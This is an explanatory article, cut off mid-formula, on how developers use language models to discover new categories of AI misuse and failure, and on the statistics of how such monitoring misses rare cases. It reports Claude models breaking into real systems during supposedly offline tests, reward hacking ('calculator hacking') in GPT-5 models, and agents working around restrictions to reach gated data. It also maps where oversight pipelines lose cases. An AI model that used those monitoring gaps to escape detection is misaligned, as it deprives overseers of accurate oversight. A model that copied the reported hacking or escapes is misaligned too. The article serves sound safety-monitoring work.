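# Judging when automated discovery of new AI misuse and failure categories is complete

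## How automated discovery works and how a category can be missed

Automated discovery uses language models to sort large collections of conversations, agent logs or incident reports into groups, in the hope of finding kinds of misuse or misbehaviour that nobody has listed beforehand. AI developers adopted it because their older tools rely on a list of known harms. A classifier, the usual safeguard, learns to recognise particular harms such as spam or fraud, and tends to miss harms that its training did not cover. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, similarly says that evaluations and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, depend on knowing in advance what to look for. Staff also cannot read everything, because users send millions of messages a day, many of them private.

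A discovery search produces a list of categories. A category here is a kind of misuse or misbehaviour defined well enough that a second reader could recognise another case of it. An item is a single thing the search sorts, such as a conversation, an agent action or an incident report. The codebook is the written list of categories, with definitions and rules for what each includes and excludes. Developers use such lists to decide which safeguards to build and whether a model is fit to release, so it matters whether a category is missing, and even a careful reading of the list cannot show that.

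### The stages of a pipeline

Clio, which Anthropic published in December 2024, is a well-documented early system. Its pipeline starts with a sample of conversations, usually an unfiltered draw from Claude's traffic, though an analyst can narrow it first (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). In the months before the 2024 US elections, for instance, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about American politics and voting, and ran Clio on those. Once the sample is chosen, a model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants done. Each answer is called a "facet", and for open questions it is typically a sentence or two. Clio then clusters the conversations using that short text, so details the text omits cannot affect the clusters.

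An embedding model next turns each description into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get vectors close together. The k-means algorithm then sorts the vectors into clusters. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the vectors. It assigns every vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats these two steps until the assignments settle. Every conversation therefore lands in some cluster, even if it resembles nothing else in the sample. Tamkin and colleagues found that k-means works surprisingly well on conversations, which they regard as a continuum of types without clean gaps.

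A model then reads a selection of descriptions from each cluster and writes a title and summary for it. Because a large run can yield thousands of clusters, Clio groups them into broader ones, then groups those again, so that a person can start with a few dozen headings and work down. A run of 100,000 conversations, with 1,000 clusters at the base, 100 in the middle and 10 at the top, would cost an estimated $48.81 in model fees.

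Clio's categories lose detail at each higher level. In WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, one user asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while fine-tuning a language model. Clio filed the conversation under technical guidance on language model development at the base level, machine learning algorithms and models at the middle level, and "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields" at the top level. That top category also included a question about which concepts are real epistemologically but not metaphysically.

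In the last stage, analysts browse the clusters as a map or a tree and can colour them by other facets, such as language. Research runs drop clusters below a minimum size to protect privacy, but safety runs keep them. In safety work, authorised staff can trace a suspicious cluster back to the accounts behind it. One large cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on a single topic. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were acting together, and removed them.

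### Systems in use in 2025 and 2026

Clio is still running, under the name Anthropic Insights. Anthropic (2026) described a pilot in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and groups at Stanford and Oxford each ran their own questions on roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The categories changed with the wording of the questions. A badly worded question can put conversations in categories that misrepresent them, and such errors are hard to catch when nobody is allowed to read the conversations.

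Anthropic's safeguards staff added a second method for software that operates a computer on a user's behalf. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how a model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, typically for one user at a time. This gives a more detailed view of a single user's behaviour than Clio, which looks for patterns across many users. The instructions list potential harms but also tell the model to flag overtly harmful use that the list does not precisely describe. The system flagged attempts to buy explosive precursors for human review, although the list did not explicitly cover them.

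OpenAI applies automated discovery to a model before its release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit then searches the replies for misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued. Looking back at GPT-5.1, they show that the audit would have found "calculator hacking", a new form of reward hacking, before release. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well in training without doing what the developers intended.

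The same steps apply to agent logs, except that a description has to explain what went wrong over a long series of actions. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) does this for robots and cars. A model explains each failure from selected video frames, a second model groups and names the explanations, and each failure then goes to the groups that fit it. Software agents leave large amounts of text instead of video. For example, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026.

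Incident reports need the least summarising, but someone has already selected them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents cases in seven harm areas, from influence operations to weapons development, and states that they are the most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. Sorting such cases can add categories to a codebook but cannot show how common each category is. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also groups its examples into four categories, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around a restriction to reach gated data.

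### Discovery and detection

Detection means finding more cases of a category that the codebook already defines, while discovery means finding a category it does not define. A single procedure can do both. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) includes instructions for a model that reads failed agent runs. The model must state the most likely cause of each failure and compare it with every existing cluster description. It then assigns the run to a cluster that covers the cause, or creates a new cluster if none does. If the model interprets the existing descriptions too broadly, it will assign a new kind of failure to an existing cluster, and the run will be counted as a detection.

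The difference between detection and discovery matters most for measurement. To test detection, an evaluator collects labelled cases of a category and counts how many the detector catches. There are no labelled cases of an unknown category, so there is no equally direct way to count what discovery has missed, and a high detection score doesn't show that discovery is complete. Williams and colleagues handle the two separately. Their audit first looks for new types of misbehaviour, and staff add any that matter to the list. They then fix a grader, a model with set instructions, to measure how often each type occurs. After release, they check whether another audit finds an important class that isn't on the list. Even when a category is on the list, its rate can be hard to predict. They predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the realised rate was 35.2.

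### Three ways to miss a category

Williams and colleagues divide the problem of coverage into having enough data and having an audit sensitive enough to find what the data contain. The second part can be divided further, because a pipeline may produce no sign of a category, or may produce one that a later step discards.

**The category is not in the sample.** This can happen by chance when cases are rare, or because the developer is wrong about where to look. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. In September it reported that the scan had missed a set of transcripts that also had access, and that this set contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff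 noticed the omission while assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to some 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no further case of similar severity. The original scan missed a case, not a new category, but it would also have missed any category that appeared only in that set. Sometimes the developer does not know that a body of data needs searching. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such stream, which the company reviewed only after discovering the gap.

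**The category is in the sample, but the pipeline does not surface it.** A filter may fail to flag the conversation, or the description may leave out the part that matters. When people checked Clio's summaries, the main fault they found was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes omitted some of the user's requests, though they tended to keep the more harmful ones. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics, and each is assigned to only one cluster. A system that looks for groups is also less likely to surface a lone case, and Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

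**A category can surface and then be merged, discarded or misjudged.** A prompt's instructions can cause merging. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to sort each batch of agent logs into 8 to 14 kinds, favor fewer, clearer kinds over many narrow ones, and put every log in exactly one. These rules help make a summary readable, but they also push a failure that occurs once in a batch into the nearest larger group, even if the model described it correctly a step earlier. Other systems leave odd cases ungrouped, and their designers decide how to treat them. The clustering algorithm in *ProbeLLM* (2026) marks isolated failures as noise, whereas Gupta and colleagues flag failures that fit no group as possibly rare or previously unseen, and suggest using them to refine the list of categories.

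Investigators can misclassify an incident even after they have found and examined it. In July Anthropic called its three incidents closer to operational failures, largely because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. By September a more thorough analysis of the same three incidents had led Anthropic to conclude that this reasoning was biased and that the behaviour was a form of misalignment.

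All these losses look the same in the codebook, where the category is missing, but their remedies have little in common. A larger sample doesn't help if the summariser drops the case, nor can a better summariser make up for transcripts that nobody collected.

### What a claim of completeness can cover

No search can establish that a list of categories is unconditionally complete. Clio sorted synthetic conversations into the right broad topic 94% of the time, but Tamkin and colleagues state that it cannot conclusively prove that a pattern is absent. Evidence can support a claim of completeness only if the claim is limited to a stated population, time period, level of detail and minimum prevalence.

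The population is the set of items from which the sample is drawn. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to improve models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and, for technical reasons, any conversation with a file attached. They note that their rates best represent the conversations that remained. A kind of fraud that depends on uploading documents could therefore be common on ChatGPT but absent from their data.

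The period a search covers matters because both users and models change. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, so even a perfect search of the previous model's traffic would have produced a list that was out of date once GPT-5.1 was released.

Grain is how finely the codebook divides cases. *ProbeAgent* (2026) reports that its system condensed 1,244 agent failures from 347 test environments into 536 descriptions of failure modes. One broad class, instruction violation, contained 107 groups, and another, verification failure, contained 102. A codebook could treat those 209 groups as 209 categories or as two, and a search that is complete at the coarse level could still miss many of the finer categories. The data do not determine which division is right. Anthropic warns users of Insights that "there is often no single best way to divide the data", and that two runs on the same data will produce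 different clusterings.

Prevalence is the share of items in a population that belong to a category. However good the pipeline, it will miss categories that are too rare to appear in its sample. If one conversation in ten million belongs to a category, a random sample of 300,000 will contain 0.03 cases on average, and about 97% of such samples will contain none. A defensible claim is therefore a limited one, such as that the search would probably have found any category above a stated prevalence among consumer conversations in May, sorted under this codebook.

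### The example audit

In an invented case, the example audit, a provider wants to know how people misuse its consumer chatbot and draws 300,000 conversations at random from one month of traffic. The sample size limits how rare a category the audit can be expected to find.

A model reads all 300,000 items and flags 2,000 (about 0.67%) as possible misuse. The other 298,000 are leftovers, meaning items that a pipeline either did not flag or flagged but did not put in a category. If the model fails to recognise some kind of misuse, cases of that kind will be among the leftovers.

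The provider sorts the 2,000 flagged conversations into 40 categories. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each conversation is real misuse and belongs to exactly one category. The number of categories depends on how finely the codebook divides misuse. A coarser codebook might give 15 categories for the same conversations, and a finer one 200.

Eight of the 40 categories are singletons, which appeared exactly once in the audit, and four are doubletons, which appeared exactly twice. Those 12 categories account for 16 conversations, and the remaining 28 share the other 1,984, an average of about 71 each. The provider can be fairly confident about the 28 but less so about the eight singletons. Another random sample of the same size would probably have missed some of the singletons and might have caught categories that this one missed. Some singletons may also turn out, on a second reading,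 to be ordinary cases of a larger category described in an unusual way, in which case the audit found fewer than 40 categories.

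## How rare a category a given sample can show

A random sample can miss a category by chance alone. How likely that is depends on the category's prevalence, $p$, and the number of items in the sample, $N$. A single item drawn at random falls outside the category with probability $1-p$. If the draws are independent, all $N$ items fall outside it with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the category appears at least once with probability

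$$P(\text{at least one case}) = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

When $p$ is small, $(1-p)^N$ is almost exactly $e^{-Np}$. A 95% chance of at least one case requires $e^{-Np} = 0.05$, so $Np$ must be about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: a sample of $N$ items has a 95% chance of containing a category whose prevalence is $3/N$.

Someone who has searched $N$ items for a particular kind of case and found none can use the rule in reverse. A prevalence above $3/N$ would have produced an empty sample less than 5% of the time, so $3/N$ is the upper 95% confidence limit. Medical researchers use this limit when reporting on complications that have not yet occurred, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the classic warning that zero events do not mean zero risk. A different confidence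 level changes only the constant. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a system that classifies a sample of records to estimate how many match a description, and it uses a 90% level for rare descriptions, which gives $2.3/N$.

A pipeline may need more than one case before it forms a category. The chance of at least $m$ cases is one minus the chances of getting exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on up to $m-1$:

$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ cases}) = 1-\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\binom{N}{k}p^k(1-p)^{N-k}.$$

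For rare categories in large samples, the chance of seeing at least $m$ cases depends almost entirely on $Np$, the average number of cases. A 95% chance of at least two cases requires an average of 4.7, and a 95% chance of at least ten requires 15.7. The average has to be well above $m$ because the count varies from sample to sample. A category that averages ten cases has fewer than ten in about 46% of samples.

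### What the example audit could have found

A search's detectable prevalence is the lowest prevalence at which it would find a category with a stated probability. The invented example audit drew 300,000 conversations. If the pipeline needs only one case to find a category, the audit's detectable prevalence at 95% probability is 3/300,000, or 1 in 100,000. If the pipeline needs ten cases, the detectable prevalence is 15.7/300,000, or about 1 in 19,000.

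| Prevalence | Average cases in 300,000 | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 19,000 | 15.8 | over 99.9% | 95% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 6 | 99.8% | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 300,000 | 1 | 63% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 26% | under 0.1% |

The last two columns differ greatly. A category at 1 in 50,000 will almost certainly appear in the sample, but a pipeline that needs ten cases will usually miss it.

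These figures hold only if the model flags every case it reads. If it flags each case only half the time, the required prevalence doubles, to 1 in 50,000 for one flagged case and about 1 in 9,500 for ten. This correction works only when every case has the same independent chance of being flagged. A model that always flags one category and never flags another, equally common one also flags half of all cases, but no sample is large enough for it to find the second category.

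The eight categories seen only once in the audit are close to the limit of what it could detect. For a category seen once in 300,000 conversations, an exact 95% interval for its prevalence runs from about 1 in 12 million to 1 in 54,000, so a single case gives only a rough estimate of how common its category is. If 20 categories each had a prevalence of 1 in 300,000, the audit would miss about seven of them.

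The 95% also applies to only one category at a time. If ten unknown categories each had a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, the audit would miss at least one of them about 40% of the time. To keep that risk at 5%, the provider can allow each category a 0.5% chance of being missed. The sample would then have to contain an average of 5.3 cases of each category instead of 3, which raises the lowest detectable prevalence to about 1 in 57,000.

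Nobody knows how many unknown categories there are, but if each conversation belongs to at most one category, no more than 50,000 categories can each make up at least 1 in 50,000 of the traffic. Using this limit in the same correction, instead of a guess at the number of categories, gives a cautious detectable prevalence of about 1 in 23,000. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) makes the general point that correcting for every possible category can be too conservative, and develops intervals that cover only the categories that did not appear.

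### OpenAI's claim about GPT-5.4

Before looking at production data for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered a hypothesis, H3, that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a prevalence of about 1 in 35,000 (0.00286%) or higher. A type counted as new if, under a written rubric, it matched none of the 20 categories they already tracked. They tested the hypothesis on about 700,000 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026, after the model's release.

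The threshold comes from four numbers: the sample size, a minimum of ten appearances, at most ten new types, and a total error budget of 5%. The calculation first divides the budget equally, which leaves each type a 0.5% chance of falling short of ten appearances. It then looks for the lowest prevalence, $\theta$, that satisfies

$$P(\text{Binomial}(700{,}000,\ \theta) < 10) \le \frac{0.05}{10} = 0.005.$$

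A category that averages 20 cases has almost exactly a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The threshold is therefore 20/700,000, or 0.0000286. The chance of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, even when the events are related (the union bound). With ten categories at 0.5% each, the chance that any category above the threshold appears fewer than ten times is at most 5%.

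The audit found no new type, which Williams and colleagues describe as consistent with the hypothesis.

The limit of ten types is a guess, but the result is not very sensitive to it. Allowing for 100 types would raise the required average from 20 cases to about 24, and the threshold to about 1 in 29,500. An audit that finds no new types does not need the union bound. Its result is wrong only if it missed every type above the threshold, which cannot be more likely than missing a particular one of them. At the same 5% risk of error, an empty result would therefore support a threshold of about 1 in 45,000. An audit that finds some new types needs the union bound to support a claim that it missed no others above the threshold.

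The number of types also depends on how finely the rubric divides behaviour. A behaviour with a prevalence of 1 in 20,000 is above the threshold. If the rubric splits it into four equally common types, each has a prevalence of 1 in 80,000, which is below the threshold, so the claim covers none of them.

The most important assumption is perfect recall. Williams and colleagues assume that the audit will surface, and reviewers will approve, every new type that appears at least ten times. The audit may overlook individual cases, as long as it never overlooks the type. If it instead surfaced 90% of such types, it would miss a single new type about 10% of the time, however common that type was, and would miss at least one of ten new types about two-thirds of the time. A larger sample would not lower these rates. The evidence for high recall is one retrospective test, in which the audit found calculator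 hacking. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because that behaviour was relatively common.

The claim also covers only the traffic in the sample. Besides the exclusions already described, Williams and colleagues left out employee traffic and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and they studied only the Thinking models of the GPT-5 series. H3 covers misbehaviour by the model but not new ways users might misuse ChatGPT, although the same calculation would work for those.

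### Searching simulated traffic before release

A new model has no production traffic until it is released, so before then OpenAI can search only the simulated replies described earlier. The simulation stops after one reply per conversation because Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement.

The sample-size calculation applies to production only if behaviours are about as common there as in the simulation. The rates are usually fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Among categories that OpenAI's older test also measures and whose rate changed by at least that factor after a release, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. The older test, which uses prompts that had previously caused trouble,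 did so 54% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation's average error was no lower than that of simply assuming each rate would stay the same.

The simulation's largest errors matter most for finding rare categories. Calculator hacking was 21 times as common in GPT-5.4's production traffic as in the simulation. A sample of 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases at the production rate but only three or four at the simulated rate, with about a 0.3% chance of ten or more. A search of the simulation could therefore miss a behaviour that would be easy to find in production. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

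OpenAI also says that its method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. That limit is lower than the 1 in 35,000 in H3 because measuring a known behaviour can take fewer cases than discovering a new one. A new behaviour that occurs in 1 in 200,000 replies would have about a 97% chance of appearing at least once among 700,000 replies, but about a 0.3% chance of appearing ten or more times.

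Not every later report gives enough information for this calculation. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (2026) reports that an audit of simulated traffic found no new classes of misaligned behaviour. Its account of the search doesn't give the sample size or the number of cases needed to identify a new class, so a reader can't tell how rare a class would have to be to be missed.

### Accounts, exclusions and filters

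The calculations above treat each item as a separate random draw. Misuse is often clustered, because one account or coordinated campaign can produce hundreds of similar conversations. If the developer draws conversations at random from the whole month's traffic, this clustering does not change the chance of finding a category, which depends on how many conversations belong to it, regardless of who wrote them.

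If the developer draws accounts and reads everything in them, as a system that reviews one user at a time might do, the chance of finding a category depends heavily on how many accounts its conversations come from. Suppose the example audit's traffic consisted of 30 million conversations, 30 from each of 1 million accounts. The developer could reach 300,000 conversations by drawing 10,000 accounts. A category with 300 conversations has a prevalence of 1 in 100,000. If those conversations came from 300 different accounts, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If they all came from ten accounts, the chance would be about 10%. The correct $N$ for this design is 10,000, the number of accounts drawn, and the correct $p$ is the share of accounts with at least one case.

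Cases that cluster within an account cause problems even when conversations are sampled individually. An account that reuses one template produces nearly identical conversations, so a model that misses one will probably miss the rest. Ten cases from one account are therefore weaker evidence than ten from different accounts that the pipeline can recognise the category and that other people are doing the same thing. A developer can require cases from several accounts before counting a category as established, but only if it has account labels. Williams and colleagues removed account-linked identifiers before using their data, which protects privacy but means they can't tell from the sample alone whether ten similar conversations came from one person.

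A search cannot find a category that occurs only in traffic it excludes. Suppose a search covers 60% of a provider's traffic, and a category occurs only in the other 40%, where it makes up 1 in 1,000 conversations. The search will miss it, even though its prevalence in all traffic is 1 in 2,500, far above the detectable prevalence of the example audit. The provider can either restrict its claim to the traffic it sampled or sample the rest separately. The system in *SignalCount* handles a similar loss by giving no estimate if more than 20% of the sampled documents are too large for its classifier.

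A separate sample may be much smaller and needs its own calculation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, a kind of traffic H3 left out. OpenAI used it to compare how often two models misbehaved. If it had searched the same tasks for new categories, the detectable prevalence would have been about 1 in 18,000 for finding one case and 1 in 3,400 for finding ten.

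When a filter selects the conversations to be read, the prevalence among flagged conversations has to be converted to a prevalence in all traffic. The example audit's model flagged 2,000 conversations, so the rule of three gives 3/2,000, or 1 in 667 flagged conversations. Because flagged conversations make up 1 in 150 of the sample, this equals 1 in 100,000 of all traffic, the same answer as before, but it holds only for misuse that the filter flags. If the provider had read 500 of the flagged conversations, chosen at random, the detectable prevalence would be four times higher. If the 2,000 had come from user complaints, with no record of how many conversations the complaints were drawn from, the provider could not convert the result to a prevalence.

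### Failures that occur once in 10 million conversations

Some failures are serious enough to matter even at rates far below these thresholds. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in every 10 million conversations. A service that handles a billion conversations would produce about 100 such failures. A simulation of 1 million conversations would contain 0.1 cases on average and have about a 10% chance of containing at least one. Raising that chance to 95% would take 30 million conversations, and meeting the standard of H3, with ten appearances and up to ten types, would take 200 million.

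Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling as a future remedy. The developer divides the traffic into groups, called strata, and samples more heavily from those where it expects trouble. This over-represents those strata in the sample, so the developer weights each sampled conversation by the number of conversations it represents, which is the size of its stratum divided by the number sampled from that stratum.

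Suppose again that the example audit's traffic consisted of 30 million conversations, and that a low-compute classifier marked 300,000 of them as high risk. The provider draws 150,000 conversations from the high-risk stratum and 150,000 from the other 29.7 million. Each conversation drawn from the high-risk stratum represents two, and each drawn from the rest represents 198. A category that occurs in 1 in 10 million conversations has three cases in the month. If all three are in the high-risk stratum, the chance of drawing at least one is about 88%, compared with 3% in a simple random sample of the same size. If all three are outside it, the chance falls to 1.5%.

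Stratified sampling can find an unknown category because the developer only has to guess where problems occur, not what they look like. But the improvement depends on that guess, which is most likely to be wrong for unknown categories. The weights also make estimates unreliable for rare cases in the low-risk stratum. If that stratum held three cases and the provider happened to draw one, it would estimate that the month contained 198.

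Reweighting cannot help if the old conversations never prompt the failure. Williams and colleagues warn that a new model's abilities may bring new kinds of failure that conversations with its predecessor do not sufficiently elicit. OpenAI therefore still considers red teaming and other targeted work on rare risks necessary. Such work can produce a failure that no feasible random sample would contain, but it doesn't show how often the failure occurs in ordinary use.

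### Estimating the rate of a known behaviour

A group of related methods can estimate very low rates from small samples. Most of them rely on importance sampling, which draws from an altered distribution that makes the behaviour more common and then corrects for the alteration. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of work at the Alignment Research Center, gives the identity behind it. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in the original distribution and $g(x)$ its probability in the altered one, and let $C(x)$ be 1 if the model's output for that input shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Then

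$$P_f(C=1) = \mathbb{E}_g\!\left[\frac{f(x)}{g(x)}\,C(x)\right].$$

If the altered distribution makes an input 100 times more likely, a hit on that input counts as one hundredth of a hit. ARC tested this approach against others on small language models, using outputs with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model roughly 65,000 times, usually too few for ordinary sampling to find a case. Importance sampling gave the best estimates of any method tested.

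Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter the model instead of the inputs. They adjust its internal activations so that it produces harmful replies more readily, sample from this altered version, and reweight the results to match the original model. Their estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

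In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for rare behaviour in stages. They score each reply for severity, keep the prompts that produced the most severe replies, generate similar prompts from those, and repeat. If each stage keeps the top tenth, replies severe enough to pass four stages have a probability of about 1 in 10,000. They applied this method to excessively long and repetitive replies, using as few as 200 evaluations. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn against reading the results as rates in deployment.

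All these estimates can fail if the altered sample rarely includes some part of the behaviour. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how the few cases from such a part receive very large weights, which can make the estimate very unstable even if the sample has many other cases. For example, if the target were harmful replies in general, an unsafe model that readily writes phishing emails but almost never writes malware would cause this problem.

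None of these methods can discover a category by itself, because each starts with a test for the behaviour it measures. ARC's formula requires $C$ and Eshra and colleagues' method requires a severity score, and an auditor cannot write either one for a behaviour they cannot describe. The test can be broad, though. ARC suggests that a second model could judge whether a piece of code contains any bugs, and an auditor could similarly test whether a reply is harmful in any way. Sampling with that test would probably turn up some unfamiliar cases, but the method would estimate only the combined rate of everything judged harmful. Someone would still have to read the cases and recognise that some belong to a category missing from the codebook.

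## Where a pipeline loses rare categories that are in its data

A category can be in the sample but missing from the final list. Suppose that in six of the 300,000 conversations in the invented example audit, someone asks for a job reference from a nonexistent company to pass a landlord's checks, and the codebook has no category for this misuse. That is 1 in 50,000 conversations, so sample size is unlikely to be the problem. The audit may still fail to report fake references, because every stage of the pipeline can lose them.

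### The filter and the summary

The audit starts with a filter, and filters can catch some categories much more often than others. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and compared the scores with flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers. The two agreed fairly well across clusters, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of a cluster of unconstrained roleplay on sensitive themes. A filter with a 31% chance of catching each fake reference would catch about two of the six on average, and would miss all six about 11% of the time. Developers filter because studying everything takes more resources. Scoring an unfiltered sample a second way, as Tamkin and colleagues did, can reveal what a filter misses, but a rare category will stand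 out in a comparison of clusters only if it has its own cluster.

Suppose all six reach the summariser. Clio's prompt limits each summary to two sentences with no proper nouns, though it also calls for specificity about potential harm. A summary could read "The user asked for a reference letter for a former employee", which meets the length and privacy rules but omits the fact that makes the request misuse.

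An accuracy check may not catch a summary that leaves out the detail that would reveal a new kind of misuse. Reviewers judged 98% of Clio's summaries accurate for 100 conversations that Anthropic's tools had flagged, and 93% for 100 random ones. They checked whether each summary reflected the exchange, which is an easier test than whether it kept such a detail. A mismatch between two of the pipeline's outputs is a more useful sign. If a conversation has a concern score of 5 but its summary describes nothing wrong, the summariser has probably dropped the reason for concern.

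The limits on Clio's summaries protect privacy. About 10% of raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of summaries. A provider can keep these limits, ask a second question about each conversation, such as what, if anything, makes the request deceptive or harmful, and cluster the answers. This adds model fees for every conversation, and a question that is too narrow would again require the provider to know what to look for.

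Other pipelines discard more information. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) explains why language models get benchmark questions wrong. Its analyst model assesses each answer in detail but diagnoses only the first major error, because later mistakes often follow from it, and only a short label for that error goes on to the next stage. A rare error that usually comes after a common one would therefore rarely get a label.

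*TaxCE* (Mukku, Nanda and Pyati, 2026) takes the opposite approach with customer feedback at Amazon. Its model extracts every passage that makes a self-contained point, so one document can contribute to several topics. The model labels each passage based on the whole document, because a passage may be unclear on its own. This approach produces more text to extract, embed and sort.

### The vector follows the topic

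Even a good summary can produce a vector that is far from those of similar misuse. An embedding model will probably place "The user asked for a reference from a company that does not exist" near ordinary requests for references, because most of the meaning is the same. A request for a forged payslip involves the same kind of deception, but the model may place it near questions about payroll.

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) studied steps in which a model's reasoning departed from the documents it had been given. A second model described each faulty step in its own words, with one to three short tags, and the researchers clustered more than 30,000 of these descriptions. Many clusters followed the subject matter. Confusions about family relationships formed one cluster of 338 and confusions about places formed another of 295, although the researchers judged both to be the same error of attaching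 information to the wrong thing. People can merge such clusters afterwards when the error is common. But if an error has only six cases, spread evenly over three subjects, the two cases in each subject may never form a cluster.

The opposite problem appeared in the same data when about 10,700 deductive errors fell into a single cluster, because their descriptions were nearly all some version of "the conclusion does not follow". Pham and colleagues processed these errors again with a prompt that extracted the form of the premises, the attempted operation and the error pattern. This time the algorithm found 53 clusters, which the researchers merged into four categories. A single cluster with more than a third of the data is therefore a sign that the descriptions lack detail. Fixing this requires another pass over those cases, and somebody has to guess which details will separate them.

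Many pipelines also reduce the vectors to fewer dimensions before clustering them. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, kept 30 principal components, which held 48% of the variance. Principal components are the directions along which the data vary most. A direction that separates only six items from thousands adds very little to the total variance, so this step tends to discard it. Clustering again with more components is a simple check, but it takes more computing and can make the clusters noisier.

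### How k-means absorbs a small group

K-means never reports that a conversation fits nowhere. It tries to minimise the sum of squared distances between conversations and their cluster centres, and a small group has little influence on that sum. Take a cluster of $n$ conversations, $m$ of which are fake references, and let $d$ be the distance between the average fake reference and the average of the rest. Giving the fake references a centre of their own lowers the sum by

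$$\frac{m(n-m)}{n}\,d^2.$$

The algorithm could instead use that centre to split some other cluster of $n$ conversations into two equal halves. If the centres of the halves are a distance $s$ apart, this lowers the sum by $ns^2/4$. With six fake references among 100 conversations, separating the fake references lowers the sum more only if $d$ is at least 2.1 times $s$. Among 1,000, $d$ must be at least 6.5 times $s$. K-means will therefore tend to divide a large, ordinary topic again before it separates a rare one.

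Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge such a limit. They withhold the number of clusters they use because it could show how much coordinated activity could probably occur without showing up as a separate cluster. Their cost estimate assumes an average of 100 conversations per cluster, a size at which six cases are easy to overlook. When they checked 5,904 assignments by hand, an average of 3% of the conversations in each cluster did not clearly belong there. That is a good result for describing ordinary use, but all the cases in a category of six could fall within the 3%. Reviewers might also decide that fake references belong in a cluster about reference letters.

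Using more clusters helps keep rare categories from being lost. If the audit sorts its 2,000 flagged conversations into 40 clusters, they average 50 conversations each, and with 400 clusters they average five. Clio estimates that naming 1,000 clusters costs $3.75. The main drawback is the time people spend reading the extra clusters, because every common category also splits into many pieces.

An auditor could run a more targeted check by giving a model summaries from only one cluster and asking which of them, if any, differ in what the user is trying to do. The auditor could adapt a prompt from the evaluation in *CALLIOPE* (2026), a method for studying AI use without embeddings. That prompt mixes one summary from another cluster into a set from the same cluster and asks a model to pick out the odd one. The auditor's check takes at least one extra model call per cluster and will also turn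 up many harmless oddities.

### Density clustering and its noise

HDBSCAN, a common alternative to k-means, looks for regions where points lie close together and can leave the remaining points ungrouped, labelled as noise. It first adjusts the distance between every two points, $a$ and $b$:

$$d_{\text{reach}}(a,b)=\max\{\text{core}(a),\ \text{core}(b),\ d(a,b)\}.$$

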